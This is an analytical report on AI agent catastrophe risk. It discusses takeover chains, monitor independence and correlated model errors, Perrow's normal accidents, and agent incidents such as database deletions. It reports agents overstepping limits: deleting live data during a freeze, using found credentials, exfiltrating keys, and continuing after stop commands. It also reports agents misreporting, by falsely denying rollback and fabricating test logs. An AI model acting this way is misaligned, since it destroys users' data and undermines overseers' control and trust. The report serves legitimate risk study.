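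Patel proposes using many different models, so that a monitor built by someone else might report problems that a company's own monitor would not. Cotra doubts that freely available models could do this, because they'd be much less capable than the models they were monitoring. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk staff. That could make the early steps in the chain less dependent on one another, provided the evaluators don't rely on Claude to understand what Claude is doing.

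Two of the links don't require a misaligned agent. AI companies are deliberately handing their research over to AI, and governments will adopt AI because it is useful. Cotra thinks a rogue deployment could easily go unnoticed amid this authorised activity. Kokotajlo would slow the process by having the companies reduce the share of their computing power used for AI research to something like 10%. The share is around half at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to recent estimates.

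Some ties between the links make a takeover less likely. If someone discovers a foothold, every later link becomes harder, as when OpenAI withdrew a whole family of models in late July. The last two links also involve governments and armies, which have their own staff, suppliers and security rules. If only the first three links are closely tied, and the last two are independent at 50% each, the probability of the whole chain is about 9% instead of 30%. Cotra accepts that slower progress would give people more chances to notice a rogue deployment, but she doesn't assume they would use those chances.

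## The view that catastrophe could come from connected systems without a misaligned agent

Cotra's scenario begins with agents pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. But according to an older argument from the study of industrial accidents, breakdowns between systems can be disastrous even when each part does roughly what it was built to do. If that is right, giving every agent the right aims would still leave a serious danger.

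### Complexity and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow made the argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), partly in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow was worried about systems whose parts affect each other in ways the operators can't follow at the time (interactive complexity) and where trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in (tight coupling).

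A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and its operators know what a crack means. A university is complex but loosely coupled, and a problem in one department can go unresolved for a month without hurting the others. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) note in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island gave conflicting readings, which further confused the operators they were meant to inform. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, not because they happen often.

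Perrow also doubted that better organisation could remove the problem. Williams and Yampolskiy explain that, in his theory, spreading control among many people loosens the coupling but makes the system harder to understand, while centralising control makes it simpler but tightens the coupling. A large organisation can't do both, so it remains prone to accidents.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises a 2018 argument by Maas that AI fits this description well. AI systems are complex and opaque, they interact quickly, and their designers have to weigh safety against other goals while racing competitors. The remedies include keeping AI out of some important functions and limiting its autonomy or speed, although these two features are mostly what customers are paying for.

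### What agents add to a network

The fullest application to AI agents is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. It sorts the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists seven factors that can produce them. The factor closest to Perrow's argument is network effects, in which small changes to a network's members or the links between them cause large changes in how the whole network behaves.

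Hammond and colleagues expect networks to grow as agents replace people in them, because copying an agent takes few resources. They also expect faster interactions, and more connections because one general-purpose agent can deal with many kinds of system. Faster interactions remove slack, and extra connections create interactions nobody planned, so agents bring a network closer to meeting both of Perrow's conditions.

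Suppose 1,000 hospitals use agents to order supplies, and a news report mentions a possible saline shortage. Each agent sensibly orders an extra month's stock. Together they empty the warehouses and cause the shortage they were guarding against. Human buyers sometimes do this too, but they take days, which gives suppliers time to ration. Testing any one of these agents alone would reveal nothing wrong. Hammond and colleagues stress above all that a system can work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm globally.

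Much of the writing on this subject so far classifies possible failures without measuring them. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, rate cascading failure across connected systems as critical, but the ratings are their own judgement. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) includes "strong coupling" among its risks, meaning that agents are so close and so similar that bad behaviour spreads faster. Perrow's idea of coupling did not include similarity, but similarity matters a great deal for software agents, and researchers have been able to measure it, unlike most of the other factors.

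### Two checks with one weakness

Engineers rarely rely on a single safeguard. A plant may have two pumps, and an AI company may have one agent write a change and another review it. But one weakness can defeat two safeguards, as it did with OpenAI's package service in July. This is called a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail for the same reason. For example, if both pumps are in the same basement, one flood stops them both.

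A simple way to estimate the damage is the beta-factor model, which engineers developed for nuclear plants. It divides each safeguard's failures into those that are its own and those that it shares with the others. The shared fraction is called beta, β. If each of two checks fails with probability p, both fail with probability

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers the cases where the two checks happen to fail separately at the same moment.

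Suppose two monitors each miss 1% of dangerous actions. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same action in 0.01% of cases (1% of 1%). If 10% of each monitor's failures instead came from a cause that made both fail together, that cause alone would make both miss 0.1% of dangerous actions. The remaining failures, 0.9% for each monitor, would overlap by chance in about another 0.008% of cases (0.9% of 0.9%). In total, both monitors would miss about 0.11% of dangerous actions, about eleven times as many as if their failures were independent.

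| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Missed by two checks, per million dangerous actions | Missed by three checks, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 |
| 1% | 198 | 101 |
| 10% | 1,081 | 1,001 |
| 50% | 5,025 | 5,000 |

A third check adds almost no protection once β reaches 10%, because the model assumes that a shared cause defeats every check at once. Multiplying the three checks' miss rates would give one miss per million, but the model gives a thousand. The second check is still worth having, since one monitor alone would miss 10,000 per million.

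Two copies of one model have the same training, so they share many of the same blind spots. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power most agents, because the best ones cost so much to train. Even models from different companies learn from overlapping data.

### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected from random guessing. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

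This agreement weakens one model's ability to check another. A reviewer whose own answer is wrong can still notice a problem if the two answers differ, but it misses mistakes it would have made itself. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, the judges overrated models weaker than themselves for this reason. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that judges favour models similar to themselves.

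Taking a majority vote among models doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities separately write software to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed a screening test, and the researchers ran each of them on a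 million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. The most common fault was a geometry error in which many agents calculated the wrong circle.

Ron and colleagues still recommend using several versions, because a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Voting helped little at the 95th percentile, where a single program failed 429 times and a group of three failed 419 times, as many as the worst group. Much as the beta-factor model would predict, the failures that remained after voting were those the programs shared.

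Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the loss more directly, using 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved about 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and under 30% when all the programs came from one model. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a program must accept. This suggests that a second check would be less reliable in an emergency, when inputs are likely to be unusual.

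Using different models does help, though it is harder to say how much. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The study was also small, and some of its records were doubtful, including one set that Song excluded.

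None of these experiments gives a value of β for agents guarding a power grid or a bank. Most also used models older than today's best, and the results conflict on whether models' failures become more alike as models improve, since Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. But the experiments consistently show that the usual calculation, in which every added check multiplies the safety, is badly wrong.

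In both the Colombian study and the work of Nogueira and colleagues, no combination of models beat the best single one, so a company looking only at its own error rate would reasonably use the best model for everything. If all its competitors do the same, a flaw in that model would affect the whole industry.

### Ohio, August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to an area with about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Some places had no power for four days, and estimates of the U.S. cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces its start to Ohio, where a software fault had left control room operators unaware of the grid's condition.

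The utility FirstEnergy used a computer system to warn its operators when a line or power station had a problem. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm program stalled while processing a single alarm, and new data piled up behind it. The operators received no notice that the alarms had stopped working. At 14:41 the main server failed, and its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup, as designed. The backup failed 13 minutes later.

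The computer staff received automatic messages about both servers but didn't tell the control room. They restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had solved the problem because everything seemed to be running, but the alarms were still frozen. When a neighbouring utility called to ask about a line that had briefly disconnected, FirstEnergy's operators had no record of it. They later discounted several similar reports because their own screens showed nothing wrong.

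Between 15:05 and 15:57 three major lines failed after touching trees. Electricity moved to the remaining lines and overloaded them. At 16:05:57 another major line disconnected, and within about six minutes the north-eastern grid had broken into separate pieces.

The episode had both of Perrow's features, but at different times. For nearly two hours the trouble developed slowly enough for people to stop it, but they couldn't see it. Once it was obvious, they had only minutes to act. The backup server is also an example of common-cause failure, because it ran the same stalled program as the main server.

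### The CrowdStrike update

A single faulty update caused a wider failure 21 years later, on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can stop the whole computer. That day it sent customers a small file describing new kinds of attack to look for. The file relied on 21 inputs, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing input, Windows crashed, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

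CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled 8.5 million computers. These were fewer than 1% of the world's Windows machines, but they included some used by airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days. The insurer Parametrix estimated that America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

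CrowdStrike checked the file before sending it out. But in its own analysis, the company found that the checking program was built on the same mistaken assumption as the file, that the software would supply all 21 inputs.

Many customers had sensibly bought the same well-regarded product from CrowdStrike, so their systems all failed on the same morning. Thousands of companies whose agents run on one model could likewise fail together if an update to that model introduced a fault. CrowdStrike had sent its update file to everyone at once, and afterwards began releasing such files in stages. Hammond and colleagues recommend staged releases for AI models too. This precaution is easy to take and probably very effective, provided the fault appears before the last stage.

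### The outages of November 2026

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a run of failures in November 2026 that revived these worries. On 11 November Microsoft's email and office tools failed around the world, which the company blamed partly on a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. Two days later a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide halt in 25 years. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November. The next day Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency had outages.

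The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. Microsoft added that AI agents did not cause its own. Several large organisations can have outages in the same week by coincidence, and these failures are not evidence that software agents are bringing down infrastructure.

AI may have played an indirect part in one of them. In October AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency spoke only of scheduled routine maintenance. The two accounts are compatible, but only Clayton's remark links the patching to what happened at the NSA.

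The mechanism is still plausible. Organisations that rush to install a fix test it less, and a flaw in shared software makes them all rush in the same week. Waiting is also risky. Google reports that attackers now use AI to work backwards from a published fix to the weakness it repairs, so organisations have less and less time to test a patch safely. In Perrow's terms, AI has tightened the coupling between thousands of organisations without any agent touching their systems. Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, says AI is still better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them.

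### Organisations that rarely fail

Critics of Perrow point to organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that run complex, tightly coupled systems for decades with very few serious accidents. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations. Williams and Yampolskiy list what they have in common, including constant training, spare capacity, a culture in which people act on small warning signs, and little learning by trial and error. These organisations escape Perrow's dilemma by letting people on the spot make decisions while everyone shares the same priorities.

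Investigations of the 2003 blackout support the critics. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the body that set reliability standards for the North American grid, attributes the blackout to decisions by people and organisations. It argues that "Blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose" when somebody was responsible for trimming the tree. The joint task force also concluded that the blackout was preventable. FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed before, and the company could have added a second alarm to warn operators when the program failed.

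Perrow's own judgements limit the theory further. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that Perrow did not count the Bhopal chemical leak, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger or the Chernobyl explosion as normal accidents, but attributed them to serious management failures. If the worst technological disasters of the 1980s were avoidable, the theory does little to explain mass death. It also doesn't predict when an accident will happen, and one that is inevitable within 10,000 years is of little concern to the operators of a system that will last 30.

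Some of these objections have good replies. A disaster that better managers would have prevented still kills people, so for estimating risk, whether an accident was inevitable matters less than whether organisations make the effort to prevent it, and they often stop making it. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two theories by looking at how organisations change over time. Perrow's theory describes what can happen after the good years that his critics describe. A long run without accidents makes people complacent, and they gradually drift from the written procedures to quicker ones. When an emergency then demands close coordination, they can no longer manage it.

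AI companies have few of the features on the list. They learn largely by trial and error and finish new models every few weeks, so their staff never get decades to master one system. OpenAI's staff received a correct warning on 27 June 2026 and let the test continue. Utilities and hospitals may be more careful, but they will be using the AI companies' models.

Critics also point out that both large cascades ended in recovery. Power returned within days, and nearly all the CrowdStrike machines were working again in less than two weeks. This is strong evidence for their view, but both recoveries depended on people and tools that the fault had not reached. Grid engineers could draw power from regions that had not lost it, and technicians went from desk to desk, starting Windows in safe mode and deleting the bad file by hand.

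Recovery would be harder if the agents doing the monitoring, diagnosis and repairs all ran on the model that had failed. People might also have lost the skill to do the work themselves. No large failure of this kind has happened. Whether one could happen depends on decisions that organisations are making now, such as whether to keep a way to restart a network without AI.

### From an outage to mass death

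Even short blackouts can kill people. A study of death records attributed about 90 additional deaths in New York City to the 2003 blackout, which mostly ended there within a day or so. Texas officials counted 246 deaths from the winter storm of February 2021, when the power failed in freezing weather. Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's grid in 2017, and many homes had no electricity for months. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths there by the following February. The hurricane also wrecked roads and clinics, so the outage accounts for only some of these deaths.

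An outage would have to be much longer or wider to kill hundreds of thousands of people rather than thousands. Most essential services have reserves that last for days. Hospitals have generators and some fuel, towns have stored water, and shops have food. When these run out, the failures start to make one another worse, because lorries need fuel, filling stations need electricity to pump it, and repair crews need lorries and working telephones. Without power for pumps and treatment works, clean water stops and sewage backs up, which is probably more dangerous than the loss of lighting.

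The area of a blackout matters as much as its duration. When a blackout is regional, neighbouring regions can send fuel, generators and engineers. Little outside help would be available if a whole continent lost power, or if the neighbouring regions depended on the same failed software. Extreme heat or cold would leave less time to restore power.

Physical damage could also make an outage last. In 2003 many power stations disconnected automatically before they were damaged, so operators could restart them. Large transformers can take more than a year to replace, and no country keeps enough spares for a national grid. A software fault that only shuts equipment down is therefore far less dangerous than one that also defeats its protection. Mechanical protection that no agent can alter would prevent much of the worst harm, whatever went wrong in the software.

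Connected systems could therefore cause a catastrophe, but only if several safeguards failed together and stayed failed for weeks. Extinction is much less likely, because no misaligned agent would be trying to stop the survivors from repairing the grid.

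## How much damage software failures have done, and what limited it

The four views disagree first about whether anything limits the harm a failing agent can do. People who expect failures to stay repairable can point out that nearly all recorded losses from agents were small or temporary. Their critics can reply that these agents were clumsy and that some of their victims were lucky. Ordinary software provides another way to check whether harm is limited, because it has been failing for much longer and has no aims that could go wrong.

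### Two counts of agent failures

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examines harm during everyday work, with no attacker involved. It draws on 16,586 "issues", the public problem reports that users file on the code-hosting site GitHub, covering 13 AI models and coding tools. Three language models voted on which reports described real safety failures. They selected 789, of which human readers confirmed 547.

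Agents broke explicit instructions in 221 of the 547 incidents, destroyed files, data or code in 134, and bypassed access restrictions in 100. Many incidents fall into more than one category. Users lost data in 170 cases, suffered a security breach in 101, and lost money in 48.

Al Hasan and Biswas graded 547 incidents by severity from 1 to 5 and put 326 of them, nearly 60%, in the top two grades (176 "high" and 150 "critical"). A critical incident is one with immediate, irreversible harm, and their examples are the deletion of 3,000 lines of working code and $2,400 wasted on an oversized database. An agent had rented the database to hold 35 megabytes of data, and the developer didn't notice for six months. The worst grade therefore includes incidents that would rank near the bottom of any scale that ends in catastrophe. At least one of the 547 was a near miss, in which an agent relied on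 an eight-day-old note and planned to replace a login system that already worked.

Wang and colleagues studied how failures change as agents act with less supervision. They coded 453 of their 695 incidents as low autonomy, meaning that a person took part at each step, and 242 as high autonomy, meaning that the agent led the work. All 12 of their failure types occurred at both levels, but failures that people could see but had no real chance to stop occurred mostly at high autonomy. These made up 54 of the high-autonomy incidents (22%) and 6 of the low-autonomy incidents (about 1%). Failures that nobody could properly repair made up 8% of high-autonomy incidents and 5% of low-autonomy incidents.

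Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences like these, because the counts depend on what journalists chose to report and the high-autonomy incidents mostly involve newer systems. The first gap is still worth taking seriously, because it is large and people obviously can't interrupt an agent that finishes before anyone looks.

Neither study describes a software agent killing anyone. The deaths that Wang and colleagues mention involve companion chatbots and a driver who relied on Tesla's Autopilot. Al Hasan and Biswas do not list physical injury among the consequences they found.

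### Three deletions

In July 2025 an agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was trying out the agent and had ordered a freeze on all changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune reported. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the system's rollback function wouldn't work, but he recovered the data anyway. A more trusting user might have believed the agent and lost the data permanently. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones.

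The deletion at PocketOS, whose software handles bookings for car rental companies, was harder to undo. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), an agent was doing a routine job in a test environment in April 2026 when it ran into a credentials problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. The agent guessed that the volume belonged only to the test environment, but the volume held both the live database and its backups, and a single command appeared to delete them all.

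The founder, Jer Crane, alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, according to a copy of his post on etc md. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Crane's newest usable backup was three months old, and he spent hours helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway then restored all the deleted data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps separate offsite copies for disasters, and that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent had sent its command by a route with no delay. Railway added the delay to that route within days.

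PocketOS was therefore saved by copies that its founder didn't know he could count on. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had lost a volume through the same route, and a Railway employee told them in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were immediate and permanent. It is unclear what had deleted that customer's data, or whether anyone tried the disaster copies. The publicity around PocketOS may have helped Crane get its data back.

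In September 2026 an AI coding agent deleted about 48,000 of a developer's live working files in under two minutes, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The agent was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data, and one of its jobs was to rebuild a testing environment. The environment contained junctions, which look like folders but point to folders somewhere else, and the agent followed them into the live files. It also damaged the project's version history beyond recovery. Other programmers criticised the lack of a remote backup, which would have reduced the loss to a few hours' inconvenience.

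Each of these deletions was a mistake an agent made while carrying out an assigned task. Victims who had a professional hosting provider got their data back, while people who had to rely on their own precautions suffered the worst permanent losses. Wang and colleagues mention a similar case in which Google's Antigravity agent, asked to clear one project's temporary files, erased a user's whole drive partition. Attempts to recover the data largely failed.

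### Amazon's disputed outages

Amazon's outages could affect far more people, but outsiders can't determine how much AI contributed to them. The Decoder relays a Financial Times report about the thirteen-hour interruption in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers let Amazon's Kiro agent make some changes, and that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

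Amazon blames a user who misconfigured access controls. It says the interruption was limited to one of its 39 regions and to Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending. It also says no customer asked about the interruption, and it calls the newspaper's claim of a second such outage "entirely false".

The two accounts of the December event mostly fit together. A badly configured role allowed an agent to take a drastic action. Amazon called the involvement of AI a coincidence because a person with the same access could have made the same error, but Gizmodo points out that in this case the agent made it. Amazon responded by requiring a second person's review before anyone gets access to live systems, which is a sensible precaution on either account.

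A similar argument followed a run of failures on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. Retail Gazette's *Amazon reviews AI processes after website outages disrupt shoppers* describes four serious incidents in one week, including six hours when shoppers couldn't see prices or check out. According to Fortune (2026), an internal note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that somebody removed the reference to AI before the meeting to discuss it.

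Amazon says that AI was involved in only one of the incidents, when an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and that none of them involved AI-written code. If so, a person made the harmful change and no software agent failed in the strict sense. But a Business Insider report reposted as *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool* describes an internal review that named Amazon's tool Q as a primary contributor to an incident on 2 March, in which Amazon lost nearly 120,000 orders. Amazon sells AI coding tools and so has an interest in playing down their part, though its critics have only leaked documents as evidence.

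Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* also describes a more serious Amazon outage in October 2025, when a fault at the company's cloud business disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services for 15 hours. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, and no reports have linked the outage to an AI agent.

### When ordinary software did worse

The worst failures of ordinary software have killed people. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, killing at least three. It could treat patients with a weak electron beam, or fire a much stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. If an operator corrected the settings quickly enough, a software fault could leave the strong beam on without the target in place.

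An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained some of the same faulty code but hurt nobody, because separate electrical and mechanical locks stopped the beam. The manufacturer left these locks out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead. It also told hospitals that overdoses were impossible, which delayed the diagnosis of the fault.

Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Its staff had installed new software on seven of eight servers. The eighth still held code that the firm had stopped using in 2003, and a setting meant for the new software switched the old code on. The server then sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before trading opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Engineers then made things worse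 by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. Restoring a backup of the data couldn't recover the money, because other traders now held it, and investors had to rescue the firm.

On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time, and when that sensor gave false readings, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. During development, Boeing had raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail in a single activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The affair cost Boeing roughly $20 billion.

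California's definition of catastrophic risk sets thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Each crash killed well over 50 people, and the CrowdStrike update did more than $1 billion in damage. These programs were not intelligent, and MCAS did roughly what its designers had specified. Their faults were so harmful because the programs were directly connected to a radiation beam, a stock market or an aircraft's tail. Nothing about software itself therefore limits the harm it can do, and an agent with the same connections could kill people through an error as simple as the one at PocketOS.

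An agent can also do harm through the code it writes, long after it stops running. Wang and colleagues describe an agent made by the company Lovable that wrote a login check with the logic reversed, so it admitted strangers and blocked legitimate users. More than 170 applications shipped with the flaw, and one exposed the records of 18,697 users. A similar fault in a medical device would have to get past the testing that regulators require, which is much stricter than any a website faces.

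### What held the losses down

Speed explains surprisingly little about how bad these failures were.

| Failure | Time from first harm until it stopped | Loss | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | 9 seconds | Live database, with backups apparently gone | Yes |
| Deleted files | Under 2 minutes | About 48,000 files and their history | Not the history |
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | Over $460 million | No |
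| Amazon, December 2025 | About 13 hours | One service in one region | Yes |
| 737 MAX | Four and a half months | 346 deaths | No |
| Therac-25 | About 20 months | Six overdoses, at least three deaths | No |

The fastest software failures destroyed data, which people can back up. Failures that killed people were the slowest, continuing for months because manufacturers and regulators took so long to accept what was happening. Agents have done fairly little harm, partly because companies have mostly used them on things that can be backed up.

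Backups that the agent couldn't reach did the most to limit the losses. Keeping backups separate also matters when no agent is involved. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the data of an Australian fund worth $124 billion, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) explains that Google's own copies in other regions didn't prevent the loss. The fund recovered because it also kept a backup with another company. A host can also go offline, as Railway did in May 2026, a month after it rescued PocketOS, because Google Cloud had blocked its account.

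An agent that deletes something by mistake has no reason to look for the backup, so good backups protect against agents' mistakes as well as they protect against people's. An agent that wanted the deletion to last would have a reason to look. OpenAI's agents collected hundreds of stored credentials in July 2026, and agents like those could have reached a backup protected only by a password, but not a disconnected one.

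Narrow access kept the December outage to one service in one region. PocketOS was exposed because the agent used a token, found on the user's machine, that gave access to the customer's entire account. Abdelwahab explains that Railway offers tokens limited to a single project, but the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work needed.

Agents weaken this protection because they search for credentials they lack, whereas a contractor without a password usually asks for one. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that met an authorisation error while debugging, searched the developer's computer for secret keys and sent them to an outside service. Abdelwahab claims that an agent can't "go rogue" through Railway's new connection for AI tools because it offers only a fixed set of actions. That may be true of the connection, but the PocketOS agent caused its damage by bypassing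 Railway's safer routes.

A *manual fallback* let the car rental firms keep working from emails and payment records. On the 737 MAX, the fallback was a pair of switches that cut power to the motor moving the tail. The day before the first crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and the crew landed safely after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them work out what to do. The next day's crew never used the switches. There is little sign yet that agents have weakened this protection, but they could gradually do so if firms stop employing people who can do the work by hand.

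Agents have weakened *people noticing* more than any other protection. Nobody can step in during a nine-second deletion, and even someone who sees the problem in time may not be able to stop it. Wang and colleagues report that a director of alignment at Meta watched an agent start deleting her email and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It continued until she reached her computer, by which time more than 200 messages had been permanently lost.

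Agents also give people false information about what has happened. Al Hasan and Biswas counted 86 incidents in which agents claimed, without evidence, to have done things, and 53 in which they made up evidence such as test logs. They call the first group "deception" but make no claim about intent. People are also checking less. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that colleagues were relying on AI so heavily that "they stop reviewing the code altogether".

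Railway's 48-hour delay addresses much of this problem because it gives people two days to notice a mistake that took nine seconds. It is also inexpensive, and it works however fast or capable the agent is, as long as the agent can't switch it off. But it only suits actions that can wait, and Knight's trades and corrections to an aircraft's tail could not have waited two days. The connections that made ordinary software most dangerous are therefore also the hardest to protect this way.

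### What the record leaves out

Incident databases include only the failures that someone chose to report. Al Hasan and Biswas note that users are more likely to file an issue about a severe, visible failure, so the share of all agent failures that are serious is almost certainly lower than 60%. Public reports also omit failures that companies handle privately. Amazon published its account of the December outage only after a newspaper reported it.

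Data from Wang and colleagues give a rough idea of how many incidents are missing even from the public record. Of the incidents with "agent" in the title, one of their two databases had 20 and the other had 16, but only six appeared in both. The second database therefore included six of the first one's 20, or 30%. If it included 30% of all such incidents, its 16 imply a total of about 53, of which the two databases together contain 30. The real total is probably higher, because both databases draw on the same press coverage and so tend to miss the same events. This method can't count incidents that never became public.

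Some reports of damage are doubtful. In the support thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user says a friend's documents vanished in September 2026 on the day the friend first used OpenAI's coding agent. The agent may well have deleted them, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Early reports also stay on record after the situation has changed. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" but doesn't mention the later recovery.

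The databases also don't record how often agents work without trouble. When two people reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files or database, they also heard that this happens "extremely rarely", and readers of Slashdot (2026) were sceptical. Neither side can back up its impression without the number of runs. For the same reason, Al Hasan and Biswas warn that nobody can calculate a failure rate from their 547 cases.

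The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence too, because software agents have been in wide use for only about two years. If catastrophes occurred at random, once every five years on average, the chance of seeing none in two years would be e^(−0.4), or 67%. At one a year, it would still be about 14%. By the usual 95% standard, two years without a catastrophe rule out only rates above about 1.5 a year, and hardly anyone expects that many. Counting actions instead of years doesn't help much. Anthropic's agents made a billion or so decisions in August 2026 without a catastrophe, which rules out only rates above about three per billion decisions, or three a month at that pace.

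The record also consists largely of mistakes that agents made with the access they had. It can show that clumsy agents usually do limited damage, but it can't test the claim that much more capable agents with slightly wrong aims would do more. The Hugging Face attack is one of the few cases relevant to that claim.

Dangerous faults in older systems can stay hidden for months or years. The 737 MAX carried passengers for 17 months before its first fatal crash, and Knight Capital's old code sat unused for nine years. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, a Therac-25 had treated more than 500 patients over two years before an operator corrected a typing mistake quickly enough to trigger a radiation overdose.

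## Whether more agents and longer runs raise the risk

Software agents encounter rare combinations of circumstances much faster than the operators of one radiation machine in Tyler did. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents within a few days in July 2026, so behaviour too rare to show up in a small trial had many chances to occur.

People who call large groups of agents dangerous may mean any of four effects. More runs give rare behaviour more chances to happen. Longer runs give each agent more time to stray from its task. One agent's discovery can spread to the others through a shared service, and a shared credential lets one agent's misconduct do more damage. A company can face any of these effects without the others, and each needs a different remedy.

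### Rare behaviour in many runs

If each run has a probability p of starting something unsanctioned, and runs don't affect each other, the chance that at least one of n runs does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 10,000, a developer who tests 100 runs has a 1% chance of seeing the behaviour. In 20,000 runs, the chance of it happening at least once is about 86%, and it happens twice on average.

| Chance per run | In 100 runs | In 1,000 runs | In 20,000 runs |
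|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 18% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 2% |

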